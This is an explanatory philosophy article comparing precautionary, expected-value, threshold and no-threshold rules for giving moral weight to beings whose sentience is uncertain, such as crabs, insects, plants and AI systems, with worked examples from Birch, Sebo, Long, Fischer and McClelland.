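# How to count beings that might be sentient: precautionary, expected-value, no-threshold and threshold rules compared

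## What has to be decided, and the four rules

The ethics of uncertain sentience is the part of moral philosophy about how to treat beings that may or may not feel anything. These include crabs, ants, nematodes (microscopic worms with a few hundred neurons each), plants and some computer programs. People boil, crush, uproot and switch off such things every day without knowing whether any of them can suffer. Philosophers have proposed several rules for how to act under this uncertainty. The rules differ on which beings a person has to take into account and on how much weight to give them, and these two differences are easy to confuse.

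Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness, which covers any subjective experience, including experience (if there is such a thing) that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. To give a being moral consideration is to give its interests at least some weight, for its own sake, when deciding what to do. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the New York University philosopher Jeff Sebo explains this by comparing a person with a painting. He writes that he may have a duty not to destroy either, but that he owes this to the person partly for that person's own sake, while he spares the painting only for the sake of people who care about it. Similarly, a river can have legal rights and great value to everyone who lives along it without meriting moral consideration in this sense.

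The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests count for their own sake. The image goes back at least to the second-century Stoic philosopher Hierocles, who described a person at the centre of concentric circles, with the strongest duties to those in the innermost. In *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an interview on the Examining Ethics podcast, Sebo describes the Western history of the idea as a slow and sometimes reluctant expansion, in which more beings were included and the interests of those already included came to count for more.

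### Three questions that come apart

A cook holding a live crab faces three questions. Is the crab sentient? Should the cook give its interests any weight? And what should the cook do with it, all things considered?

Whether the crab is sentient is a matter of fact, whatever the cook decides. The cook can have a credence, written p, which is the probability, given the evidence, that the animal is sentient. A credence of zero would be hard to defend for many animals distant from us. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, rejects the idea that only mammals or only vertebrates have the right kind of brain, because complex behaviour evolved along several separate lines, in very different bodies and with very different brain architectures.

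The cook has to decide whether to give the crab moral consideration when p is somewhere between zero and one. Giving it consideration can be the right decision even if the crab turns out to feel nothing. Sebo and Long state in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that treating a being as having moral standing (meriting moral consideration) is not a claim that it has it. Treating a non-sentient being as sentient is a false positive, and treating a sentient being as non-sentient is a false negative. Any policy made without perfect knowledge risks one or the other.

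What to do with the crab is a separate decision, because one consideration can outweigh another. Sebo and Long use drunk driving as an example. Most people think it is wrong because it carries a fairly small chance of hurting someone. If a child is dying and can only get to the hospital if a drunk parent drives, driving may no longer be wrong, but the risk to others on the road still counts in the decision.

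In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a working group that reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and the British government took its advice to bring these animals under animal welfare law. Birch calls such animals sentience candidates, meaning that there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient and enough evidence to design precautions. Octopuses and lobsters both qualify, but his recommendations for them differ. Sebo (2024) reports in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that Birch recommends a ban on octopus farming, because he doubts that anyone can farm so complex an animal humanely, but only reforms such as stunning before slaughter for lobsters.

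The four rules determine only how much consideration a being gets. Each rule uses a given value of p to set a weight, which is then one of the factors in deciding how to treat the being.

### The working assumption

All four rules need some link between sentience and moral consideration. The usual assumption is that sentience is enough, so if a being can have good or bad experiences, its interests count. Rival accounts base moral standing on being human, being rational, being alive, being a whole such as a species or ecosystem, or having relationships with particular people. Pluralists combine several of these grounds.

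The assumption leaves open that something without sentience also counts, so someone who thinks that all living things matter can accept it too. When a rule gives a being zero weight, the zero covers only the weight the being might get for possibly being sentient. The being is excluded from the moral circle only if one also holds, as Sebo does, that sentience is necessary for mattering.

Even the weak version has critics. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that philosophers disagree over whether consciousness is necessary for moral status, sufficient, or neither, and that the answer may depend on the science. If panpsychism is true and everything is conscious, consciousness is sufficient for moral status only if everything has moral status. This is less of a problem for sentience, since a panpsychist might accept that a stone has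 some experience but deny that the experience is pleasant or painful. Sebo and Long argue in terms of consciousness and treat it as a stand-in for sentience. They think that anyone who can build a conscious machine will probably also be able to build one with good and bad experiences. The four rules have the same form whether p refers to consciousness or sentience.

A separate dispute is whether some beings known to be sentient have a higher moral status than others. Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If an elephant has a stronger claim to rescue than a mouse, in his view, that is because the elephant can suffer more. Shelly Kagan holds that the same amount of suffering also matters more in the elephant, because the elephant has a higher moral status. Birch sides with Singer, and told the podcast 80,000 Hours that sentience gives a being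 moral standing and that no sentient being has a higher standing than another. The formulas below follow Singer and Birch in using only welfare capacity, written w, which is how much good or bad a being could experience if it were sentient, with a human set at 1. A follower of Kagan would have to multiply by a further factor for status.

### Where the rules come from

The underlying difficulty is the old problem of other minds, which arises because nobody has direct access to anyone else's experience. In *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, Beyleveld and Pattinson restate and defend a precautionary answer from 2000 to a related version of the problem. Their version concerns agency, and asks whether a being that appears not to be an agent might be one after all.

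Writers on animals were also using both precaution and expected value well before anyone compared them. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* (Knutsson and Munthe, 2017) sorts the earlier literature into authors who appeal to erring on the side of caution or to the benefit of the doubt, and authors who calculate expected value, among them Kai Chan and Oscar Horta. It classes the expected-value approach as a kind of precautionary reasoning, broadly conceived. "Precautionary" is sometimes the name of one rule and sometimes a label for any approach that takes possible sentience seriously. Birch and Sebo both describe their books as precautionary in the second, looser sense.

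The comparison in its present form comes from Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, a paper that grew out of an essay he had put online in 2015. He evaluates three principles for cases of uncertainty about sentience:

- The incautionary principle permits us to treat the other being as non-sentient.
- The precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient.
- The expected-value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

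Sebo concludes that the incautionary principle is the least plausible of the three. He argues that under either of the other two, we ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. This makes morality more demanding than we might have thought, and we are more often clueless about what it requires.

Sebo argues against the incautionary principle with an example in *Moral Circle Explosion*. Suppose I am 90% confident in a theory of mind on which plants feel nothing, and 10% confident in a theory on which they are sentient. The incautionary principle lets me ignore the 10%. Sebo thinks this is plainly wrong, for the same reason that it would be wrong to kill someone because a moral theory I am 90% confident in permits it, when the theory that gets my other 10% forbids it. He told Examining Ethics that it would be hubris to make life-or-death decisions by presuming that our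 present views are correct, given how badly earlier generations went wrong on the same subject.

This appeal to intuition is persuasive at 10%, but less so at one in a billion, where many people would feel no guilt about proceeding. The incautionary principle is in effect a threshold rule with the threshold at or near certainty. Taken strictly, it would let me disregard other humans, since I cannot observe their experiences either. Rejecting it rules out a threshold that high, but leaves open whether there should be a threshold at all and, if so, how low it should be. The 2018 list of three principles does not treat that question separately.

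### Three supercolliders

Sebo and Long supplied the missing part in their 2023 argument that some AI systems will merit moral consideration by 2030. They illustrate the options with an imaginary machine that smashes particles together and might create a black hole that swallows the planet.

Suppose one such machine has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing this and another has a 1-in-100 chance, and the disaster would be equally bad either way. Under the precautionary principle, as Sebo and Long interpret it, we assume that the harm will occur and ask whether the benefits of the machine outweigh it. Under the expected-value principle, we multiply the harm by its probability before comparing. If the disaster is eight billion human deaths and nothing else, the precautionary principle counts all eight billion against each machine, while the expected-value principle counts eight million against the safer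 machine and 80 million against the riskier one. Oddly, the precautionary principle, read literally, would give a physicist who had to build one of the two no reason to pick the safer one.

Now take a third machine, with a 1-in-a-quintillion chance (1 in 10<sup>18</sup>) of creating the black hole. The question here is whether to count the risk at all. We count every risk on what Sebo and Long call the "no threshold" view, but may neglect risks below some small probability on the "low threshold" view. Someone who takes the low-threshold view and sets the threshold above one in a quintillion counts nothing against this machine. Someone who combines the no-threshold view with expected value counts eight billionths of one death against it, which almost any benefit would outweigh. Sebo and Long note how small such weights are. They don't work through the combination of no threshold with precaution,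 but it would count eight billion deaths against the third machine, the same as for the other two.

Sebo and Long extend this reasoning from machines to beings. If a being has some chance of being conscious, they argue, there is some chance that it can be harmed, so we have to consider whether our actions might harm it. For the sake of argument they set the bar at one in a thousand, which they regard as generous to sceptics. But the probability in the supercollider case is of harm, while for a being it is of sentience. Suppose a crab has a 1% chance of being sentient and some action has a 5% chance of injuring it. The crab's chance of sentience is above one in a thousand, but the chance that the action causes any felt harm is 1% of 5%, or one in two thousand, which is below the bar. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to be clear about which probability it applies to. In the four rules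 it is p, the credence in sentience.

### Two questions, four combinations

The supercollider example separates two questions that the 2018 list had combined: which chances count, and how much weight to give those that do. Sebo (2024) identifies these as distinct open issues, asking whether a being with a one-in-a-million chance of mattering merits consideration, and whether beings with a higher chance merit more consideration than beings with a lower one.

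Two of the rules determine which chances count. The no-threshold rule counts every being with a credence above zero, while the threshold rule counts only beings with a credence of at least t. The other two determine how much a counted chance weighs. The precautionary rule treats a being that counts as if it were certainly sentient, while the expected-value rule multiplies its welfare capacity by its credence. A complete procedure needs one rule of each kind, so there are four possible procedures. The table gives the weight of a being in each.

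| | Precautionary rule | Expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No-threshold rule** | w if p > 0 | p × w |
| **Threshold rule** | w if p ≥ t, otherwise 0 | p × w if p ≥ t, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a being has a welfare capacity of 0.1, our credence that it is sentient is 2%, and the threshold t is one in a thousand. The credence is above the threshold, so the being's weight is 0.1 under both precautionary rules and 0.002 under both expected-value rules. If the credence is instead one in a million, the being's weight is zero under both threshold rules, but without a threshold its precautionary weight is still 0.1 and its expected-value weight falls to one ten-millionth.

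The precautionary rule requires a precise t. When the credence that a being is sentient rises past the threshold, its precautionary weight jumps from zero to w, while its expected weight jumps only from zero to t × w. If t is one in a thousand, the second jump is a thousand times smaller. Someone who weighs by expected value can therefore leave t vague, at least while the beings in question are few.

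The top-left cell has few defenders. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) is officially neutral between precaution and expected weight, but that Sebo tells readers in the chapter titles to assume that a being matters if it might. They doubt that he means this literally, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will occur. Sebo and Long avoid this problem by defining both principles to apply only to non-negligible risks. Their precautionary principle therefore includes a threshold, and so does their expected-value principle, where it is much less necessary.

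Which beings are in the moral circle depends only on which chances of sentience count. At the same threshold, the precautionary and expected-value circles contain exactly the same beings, and with no threshold both contain everything with a credence above zero. So the common summary of the debate, that precaution gives a broad circle and expected value a hierarchical one (whose members carry unequal weight), is wrong about breadth as it stands. In practice the expected-value circle is often the larger, because people who favour precaution tend to want a threshold, for the reason given above, and people who favour expected value can do without one.

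The half about hierarchy is closer to the truth, but a precautionary circle is flat only if all its members have the same welfare capacity. Otherwise it has ranks too, and these may differ from the ranks under the expected-value rule. For example, one animal might be very probably sentient but capable of little welfare (p = 0.9, w = 0.1), while another is probably not sentient but would be capable of much more if it were (p = 0.1, w = 0.5). The precautionary rule gives the second animal five times the weight of the first (0.5 against 0.1), while the expected-value rule gives it less weight than the first (0.05 against 0.09).

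## Estimating the chance that a being is sentient

The four rules require different degrees of accuracy in the estimate of p. The no-threshold rule requires only knowing that p is above zero. The threshold rule requires knowing whether p is above or below t, so a rough estimate is enough when p is far from t. The expected-value rule multiplies by p, so it requires a number, and an estimate that is ten times too high gives the being ten times too much weight. The precautionary rule requires no more accuracy than the test used to admit a being, because p is not used after the being passes that test.

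Researchers estimate the chance that a being is sentient in two main ways. For animals, they mostly look for anatomical and behavioural signs associated with pain and count how many a species shows. For AI systems, they mostly start from theories of consciousness, ask what each theory requires, and combine the answers.

### Counting markers

The working group that Birch led in 2021 produced a checklist of eight criteria, four about the nervous system and four about behaviour. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, describe them as follows:

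1. Nociceptors: the animal has receptors that respond specifically to noxious (harmful) stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions: it has brain regions that can combine information from several senses.
3. Integrated nociception: nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Analgesia: chemicals that act on the nervous system, whether the animal's own or drugs such as opioids and local anaesthetics, change how it responds to noxious stimuli.
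5. Motivational trade-offs: it weighs a threat or injury against a possible reward.
6. Flexible self-protection: it tends, guards, grooms or rubs the injured part of its body.
7. Associative learning: it learns to connect a neutral cue with a noxious stimulus and finds new ways to avoid the stimulus.
8. Analgesia preference: when injured, it learns to take painkillers, prefers places where it can get them, or puts them ahead of other needs.

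Reviewers collect the published studies on a group of animals, often a whole order such as the flies, and rate their confidence that the group meets each of eight criteria. Ratings range from very low to very high, and a criterion counts as met only if it is rated "high" or "very high". Meeting at least five criteria is strong evidence of sentience, which in this framework means that lawmakers should treat the animals as sentient in animal welfare law. Gibbons and colleagues extended the framework from octopuses and decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and shrimps) to insects in 2022, and found that cockroaches and termites met six criteria, as did flies and mosquitoes.

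A pass does not correspond to any value of p. Fischer and colleagues stress that no proponent has claimed that meeting five criteria raises the probability of sentience above one half, or above any other figure. Some things almost everyone considers non-conscious meet several of the criteria. Unconscious humans meet four, because they have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and pathways between them, and they respond to painkillers. Rats with a disconnected cerebrum still protect their injuries flexibly, and cats in the same condition are still capable of some basic associative learning. The framework is designed to allow false positives of this kind, to avoid missing animals that do suffer. It suits the threshold rule, which needs only a yes or a no, but it does not supply the probability that the expected-value rule requires.

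Fischer and colleagues defend the standard of five criteria out of eight with a historical case. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to all warm-blooded animals, including birds. Based on the studies available in 1969, birds would have met only three of the criteria. Researchers had found integrative brain regions, responses to painkillers and some avoidance learning, mostly in pigeons, but nobody had tested birds for motivational trade-offs or a preference for painkillers. Fischer and colleagues argue that if it was right to protect birds when they met three criteria, requiring five is demanding enough now. Insects, taken as a single class, would meet seven of the eight.

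One objection is that we approve of the decision because birds were likely to be sentient, whatever the journals contained. Fischer and colleagues reply that this was much less obvious in 1970, when behaviourism was still influential and many people thought that consciousness required a neocortex or language. They describe the beliefs of the time fairly, but our approval may rest on what we have learned since, in which case it is a poor guide to how much evidence is enough. The 1970 law also left out birds in research and farming, where protection would have cost the most, so the case supports a low bar for evidence better for cheap measures than for expensive ones.

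Converting the checklist into a probability runs into the problem of double-counting. Any animal that meets criterion 3 must also meet criteria 1 and 2, so one discovery about nerve pathways can supply three of the five points. Suppose we start with a 10% credence that an animal is sentient, and each marker is twice as likely in a sentient animal as in a non-sentient one. Five independent markers would double the odds five times, from 1:9 to 32:9, and raise the credence to 78%. If all five are signs of the same underlying trait, the odds double only once, and the credence rises to 18%.

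Fischer and colleagues propose several changes that would reduce false positives. At present, a criterion scores zero both when nobody has studied it and when a good study has shown that the animal fails it. They would count such a failure as evidence against sentience. They would also weight the criteria and the quality of the studies. For example, a preference for painkillers might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points and robust evidence all of them. The exact scores would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could check whether their disagreements about them changed the verdict.

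Fischer and colleagues also propose using evolutionary history instead of grading whole orders at once. Most of the data on the order that contains bees and wasps come from fairly large social species, but most species in the order are tiny solitary parasitic wasps, so the order's grade may be too high for them. The rating for fleas may be too low. It is very low because nobody has looked for nociceptors in them, even though they are close relatives of flies and every insect studied so far has at least some of the genes involved. Fischer and colleagues expect such refinements to change which protections are warranted, but doubt that they would remove the case for some caution towards some insects.

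### Multiplying conditions

Sebo and Long took the other route in the 2023 paper that set the threshold at one in a thousand. They listed conditions that various theorists consider necessary for consciousness. They assigned each condition a chance of being necessary and a chance that no AI system will meet it by 2030. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the condition prevents any AI system from being conscious by then. The figures are now of historical interest as forecasts, but the method is still a good example of this approach.

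| Condition | Necessary | Not met by 2030 | Stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological material or function | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Embodiment | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Perception of objects in an environment | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Self-awareness | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Agency (setting and pursuing goals) | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Global workspace (broadcasting information throughout the system) | 70% | 70% | 49% |
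| Higher-order representation (of one's own mental states) | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Recurrent processing (feedback loops) | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Attention schema (a model of one's own attention) | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| X factor (anything the list has missed) | 75% | 90% | 67.5% |

An AI system can be conscious only if none of the ten stands in the way. Subtracting each figure in the last column from one and multiplying the results gives

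0.20 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.44 × 0.625 × 0.325 ≈ 0.00105,

or about one in a thousand. Sebo and Long do not offer this as their own estimate. They chose inputs more sceptical than their actual views in order to show how much scepticism a person can have and still end up at the bar. They also point out that "0.105%" is more precise than anything that went into it.

The result is so close to the threshold of one in a thousand that small changes in the inputs decide whether the machine counts. If the chance that consciousness requires biology goes from 80% to 85%, too small a difference for anyone to detect on a question like this, the estimated chance that the machine is sentient falls to 0.08%. Someone using that threshold would then leave the machine out, while someone who weighs by expected value would only cut its weight by a quarter.

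Multiplying in this way also assumes that the conditions are independent. Sebo and Long call that assumption "very likely false", though they expect that meeting one condition usually makes it easier to meet others, which would raise the true figure. If the four conditions at 49% were always met or unmet together, they would act as a single obstacle and the answer would rise from 0.1% to about 0.8%. Without any assumption about how the ten obstacles overlap, the figures in the last column of the table are compatible with any answer from zero to 20%.

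The X factor is an allowance for what nobody has thought of yet, and it cuts the result by two thirds. The machine's one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient is low partly because of this large allowance for ignorance, and it could change a lot with the next good argument or experiment. By contrast, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a raffle comes from counting the tickets, so thinking harder would not change it.

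The table leaves out the view, held by some theorists, that consciousness requires very little, perhaps only information processing or simple representations of the world. Sebo and Long think there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that some view of this kind is right and that near-future AI systems meet its conditions. If so, that chance alone would reach the bar, regardless of the probabilities in the table's ten rows.

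### Averaging theories

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has since built a much larger model, described in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026). It averages over 13 "stances", whereas Sebo and Long multiplied the probabilities of conditions. Some stances are scientific theories and others are informal views, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. Experts estimate the probability that a system has each of 206 indicators, such as an internal model of itself. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence, and under each stance, some of these features count as evidence of consciousness.

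Every system starts with a one-in-six probability of being conscious, or odds of 1:5. On a stance that gives a feature "strong support", the feature is eight times as likely in a conscious system as in a non-conscious one. Finding that feature would raise the odds to 8:5, a probability of 62%, before the full model's further adjustments. Each stance produces its own probability, and the overall figure is their average, weighted by how plausible experts rated each stance in a small pilot survey.

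The choice between multiplying and averaging matters a great deal for small probabilities. Multiplying brings the estimate close to zero if even one obstacle to sentience is nearly certain, while averaging keeps it well above zero as long as one theory assigns a substantial probability. For example, if 13 stances are weighted equally and one gives a 50% chance of sentience, the average is almost 4% even if the other twelve give zero. With a threshold of one in a thousand, an averaging model will therefore admit nearly any system that has a substantial chance of sentience under at least one theory.

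Shiller and colleagues found that the combined evidence counts against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, lowering its probability below the starting point of one in six. This evidence is not decisive, and it is much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple early chatbot. The evidence strongly favours consciousness in chickens and very strongly favours it in humans. The language models they assessed are now two years old. *The Economist* used Shiller and colleagues' model and indicators, with updated data and a new calibration, for an article in August 2026.

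The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. Suppose the evidence about some system halves the odds that it is conscious. Someone who started at one in six ends at one in eleven, and someone who started at one in a thousand ends at about one in two thousand, so with a threshold of one in a thousand, only the first person would count the system. Shiller and colleagues chose one in six partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. They regard the direction and strength of the evidence, and the ranking of systems, as more reliable than the probabilities. In a comment thread under *Digital Consciousness Model results and key takeaways*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the team warned readers against plugging the results directly into back-of-the-envelope calculations, which is more or less what the expected-value rule requires.

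Both models estimate the chance of consciousness, which is only a ceiling on p, the chance of sentience.

### Signs that a machine can copy

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about pain, pleasure and inner life, so they may produce the signs of feeling without any feeling behind them. A fly that rubs an injured leg has not learned to do so from human writing. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland 2026) describes an experiment in which Keeling and colleagues told language models that some options came with pain or pleasure, and found that the models traded these off against other things. This behaviour would help to satisfy criterion 5 in an animal, but in a language model it may be a learned response, or the model may be playing a character whose preferences it does not share.

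In an earlier paper, *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) concludes that it is appropriate to deny that current language models are conscious. He argues that their reports of experience are not evidence of consciousness, because we know how the models come to produce them and the process is completely unlike the one behind human reports. But this explanation only cancels the evidence that the reports seemed to provide. It returns p to its value before anybody read the output, which could be one in ten or one in a million, depending on the considerations in the two models above.

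### Whether there is a number to find

McClelland is agnostic about whether Challenger-AI would be conscious. This is a hypothetical machine that works on the same principles as present systems but has every feature that would be strong evidence of consciousness in an organism. He argues that no verdict on it would be justified, not even a tentative one, because nobody can explain why a given process comes with experience at all. Without that explanation, we can only infer which processes matter from the cases we have studied, and these are all organisms.

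One theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The experiments behind it are equally consistent with broadcasting being enough for consciousness in anything, including a computer, and with its being enough only in living tissue. McClelland calls this limit on the evidence an "epistemic wall" and says that people who confidently predict conscious machines and people who confidently rule them out both go beyond it on faith. Listing markers from many theories does not help, because the evidence for each marker has the same limit. The limit does not apply to chimpanzees and other animals, so his argument is not an objection to using markers for them.

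McClelland holds that we have no evidence either way about whether Challenger-AI is conscious, so no credence is warranted, not even the cautious 50% that evenly balanced evidence might suggest. We would then have no number to multiply under the expected-value rule or to compare with t under the threshold rule. Since McClelland accepts that the machine might be conscious, we could still include it under the no-threshold rule and then weight it under the precautionary rule, but this is the only combination that would work, and the one that hardly anybody defends.

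Birch, whom McClelland quotes, replies to agnostics that practical and legal contexts force a choice. A regulator who does nothing about Challenger-AI has in effect treated its chance of sentience as too small to matter. Sebo and Long add that doubts about whether we can know other minds should leave us uncertain whether AI is conscious, rather than certain that it isn't. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of empirical work, assumes that the methods of cognitive science can narrow the range of plausible answers without first explaining why experience exists.

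Perhaps the best reply is that evidence from organisms weakens gradually as beings get more distant from humans, with no point at which it suddenly becomes useless. Megan Peters, whom McClelland cites, holds that our starting probability of consciousness should fall with that distance. On her view, a machine is more distant than a crab, but we can still learn something about it from organisms. Anyone who takes seriously the hypothesis that broadcasting is enough for consciousness in any material already has some credence that Challenger-AI is conscious. McClelland is right that experiments on organisms cannot fix how large that credence should be. The resulting range is very wide, but it is still enough for some decisions.

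### Uncertainty about the probability itself

In August 2026 McClelland used this uncertainty to object to precaution. A precautionary policy, as McClelland describes it, applies only to AI systems whose probability of sentience is above some threshold. Any estimate for an AI system has a sizeable margin of error, and if that margin includes the threshold, we cannot be confident that the policy applies. If the threshold t is 0.1% and our best estimate for some machine is "between 0.01% and 1%", the precautionary rule gives the machine either its full weight or none, and we cannot tell from the evidence which.

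One reply is that someone unsure about a probability can still act on an average, but the average depends on how much trust each estimate gets. If 0.01% and 1% get equal trust, the average is about 0.5%, which is above the threshold, so the machine counts. With 95% of the trust on the lower figure, the average drops to about 0.06% and the machine does not count. An agnostic will say that no evidence supports either split. The objection therefore has force against a precise threshold combined with the precautionary rule, for beings whose range of estimates includes the threshold t. It has much less force when the whole range is on one side of t, or under the expected-value rule, where crossing a low threshold changes little.

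Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on AI that might be conscious, and Schwitzgebel and Garza have argued against creating any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. McClelland thinks such a ban fails because people will disagree about which systems it covers. They disagree, for example, about whether we can confidently rule out consciousness in current language models.

His own suggestion is to ask a different question. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know that they have no colour experiences, and we know it without deciding whether sharks are conscious. In the same way, researchers could ask whether an AI system has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. In the terms used here,

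p = (chance of valenced states) × (chance of consciousness, given such states).

If the first factor is at most one in ten thousand, so is p, whatever the second factor is. McClelland expects ordinary research to make progress on the first factor but not on the second. He admits that valence has its own difficulties, including that a system may be imitating its training data and that it is unclear whether a system without a body can have valenced states at all.

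The method is much better at ruling out sentience than at establishing it. If the chance of valenced states is 90%, p could still be anywhere from zero to 90%. McClelland therefore recommends that developers avoid building AI with valenced states, and accepts that this would be a drawback if advanced AI turned out to need them.

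## Counting every chance, however small: the no-threshold rule

Under the no-threshold rule, a being with a one-in-a-million chance of sentience belongs in the moral circle just as much as one with a one-in-ten chance.

### The case against a cutoff

Any cutoff above zero means ignoring some chance that a being is suffering, and the ignored chances can add up. Suppose we leave out every kind of organism with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of sentience, and there are a million kinds with a one-in-a-million chance each. On average, one of those million kinds is sentient. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is sentient is about 63%.

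Past cutoffs have also often been too narrow. Sebo writes that fifty years ago many experts believed that only humans were sentient, and that opinion has since expanded to include other mammals, then other vertebrates, and now many invertebrates. He adds that wrongly excluding beings has been more common than wrongly including them. Later generations will probably expand any cutoff drawn today.

I think this history is better evidence against setting p at zero than against having a cutoff. If an expert in 1970 was certain that fish felt nothing, even the no-threshold rule would have left them out. If the expert gave fish a 5% chance of being sentient, that rule would have counted them, but so would a threshold of one in a thousand. The mistakes we know about concern animals that now seem fairly likely to be sentient, so sensible estimates and a low threshold would have been enough to avoid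 them.

Kai Chan's *Ethical Extensionism under Uncertainty of Sentience* (2011) argues for the rule more directly. Ethical extensionism starts from duties to humans and extends them to other beings, usually by drawing one or more lines of moral standing. Chan wants to avoid drawing any. He argues that every living organism has a non-zero probability of sentience, and that uncertainty about a being's sentience should affect how strong our duties to it are but cannot justify excluding it. He concludes that we certainly have duties to non-human organisms, although these may often be minor. On his view, we can be certain that we have a duty to an oak tree without knowing whether it feels anything, because the duty depends only on the possibility that it does.

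Chan distinguishes his view from giving organisms the benefit of the doubt, an approach he thinks excludes some beings without justification and dilutes our duties. But a defender of thresholds can agree that uncertainty is no reason to exclude a being and still exclude an oak because its chance of sentience is too small. Chan must also show that no chance is too small, and uncertainty alone does not establish that.

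Nematodes and plants are the usual test cases, and Sebo gives both a "low but non-zero" probability of sentience. It seems plausible that consciousness takes more than a nematode's few hundred neurons. On the other hand, nematodes pursue some stimuli and avoid others, and they share an evolutionary history with animals that might be sentient. Plants have no neurons, but in some sense they perceive, learn, remember and communicate. Sebo leaves open whether we may ignore negligible risks. If we may, whether nematodes and plants belong in the moral circle depends on how low their probability of sentience is. The no-threshold rule includes both, because it counts any being with a non-zero probability of sentience.

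### A circle without an edge

Chan applies his argument to living organisms, but it does not depend on their being alive. If a small chance of sentience is enough reason to count an oak tree, it should be enough to count a thermostat or a stone, unless their chance is exactly zero.

It makes sense never to set a credence at exactly zero, because evidence changes a credence by multiplying the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person with zero credence that stones are sentient could never change her mind, whatever anyone discovered about stones, so she would do better to choose a tiny number. Under the no-threshold rule, however, that tiny number is enough to bring every stone into the moral circle.

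The same reasoning also counts particles. In *Just How Big Should "The Moral Circle" Be?*, an interview on the Sentientism podcast, Sebo says that about 7% of professional philosophers accept or lean towards panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious. If we give panpsychism a 1% chance of being true, and an electron's experiences a one-in-a-million chance of feeling good or bad if it is, then the electron has a one-in-100-million chance of sentience. Sebo suggests that particles may lack whatever makes experience pleasant or painful, and so might fall below the threshold. Only someone who uses a threshold can give that reply. Sebo had planned to argue for including vertebrates, many invertebrates and some future AI systems, and says he was distressed to find that his arguments might commit him to including plants, fungi and microscopic organisms as well.

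The moral circle is meant to separate beings whose interests we must consider from things we may use as we like. If everything is in the circle, including both a child and the gravel she is standing on, membership no longer marks that distinction, and we have to draw it by how much weight we give each member. Chan already relies on weight when he says that our duties to simple organisms are often minor.

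The rule also makes it unclear how many beings there are to count. Sebo asks whether an ant colony might be sentient in addition to the ants, and whether each of an octopus's brains might be a subject in addition to the octopus. We can ask the same question about any collection of objects. A heap of 50 stones contains about 1.1 quadrillion different collections (2<sup>50</sup>, less one for the empty collection). If each had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being sentient, with the welfare capacity of a human, the heap's total expected weight would be slightly greater than one person's. Nobody should accept that, so a follower of the rule cannot give every unlikely candidate the same very small probability. The probabilities have to fall as fast as the number of candidates grows, and we have no evidence about how fast that is.

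### Full weight for everything

Combined with the precautionary rule, the no-threshold rule treats every object as certainly sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if microbes had the same weight as humans, taking antibiotics would appear monstrous. Giving each microbe much less weight does not avoid this problem, because there are so many of them. Suppose a sentient bacterium would have a billionth of a human's welfare capacity, and a course of antibiotics kills a trillion bacteria. The bacteria then have the weight of a thousand people, so under the combined rules the patient should go without the drug, however unlikely it is that bacteria feel anything.

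We also can't work out from this combination what to do instead. Even if we assume that a stone is sentient, we don't know whether moving it would please it, hurt it or make no difference to it. Every action moves, heats or breaks a vast number of objects, and if they all have full weight, these unknown effects outweigh the known effects on people and animals. If we also treated every possible harm as certain, the problem would get worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some possible harms are incompatible, since a victim cannot both die now and feel pain later, so we cannot consistently assume that they will all happen.

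They also quote Sebo's remark that he should not devote his life to the microbes on and in his body, and complain that the basis for this is unclear. This combination of rules would give him no basis for it. He would need a threshold or some way of giving unlikely candidates less weight.

### Tiny weights, large totals

The expected-value rule gives less weight to beings that are less likely to be sentient. If each bacterium has a one-in-a-billion chance of being sentient, and would count for a billionth of a human if it were, the trillion killed by the antibiotics together count for a millionth of a person, so the patient can take the drug. Chan's minor duties require this version of the no-threshold rule, and it gives sensible answers in everyday cases.

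Even a tiny weight can produce a large total if there are enough beings. Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the money. In Sebo's version, a very low chance that microbes are sentient is multiplied by a very large number of microbes, so microbes may take priority over us. His reply, as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report it, is largely practical. If humans survive long enough, they may colonise the galaxy and create far more microbes, or other happy beings, than Earth could hold. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that this reply protects humans only as long as we are useful for that purpose.

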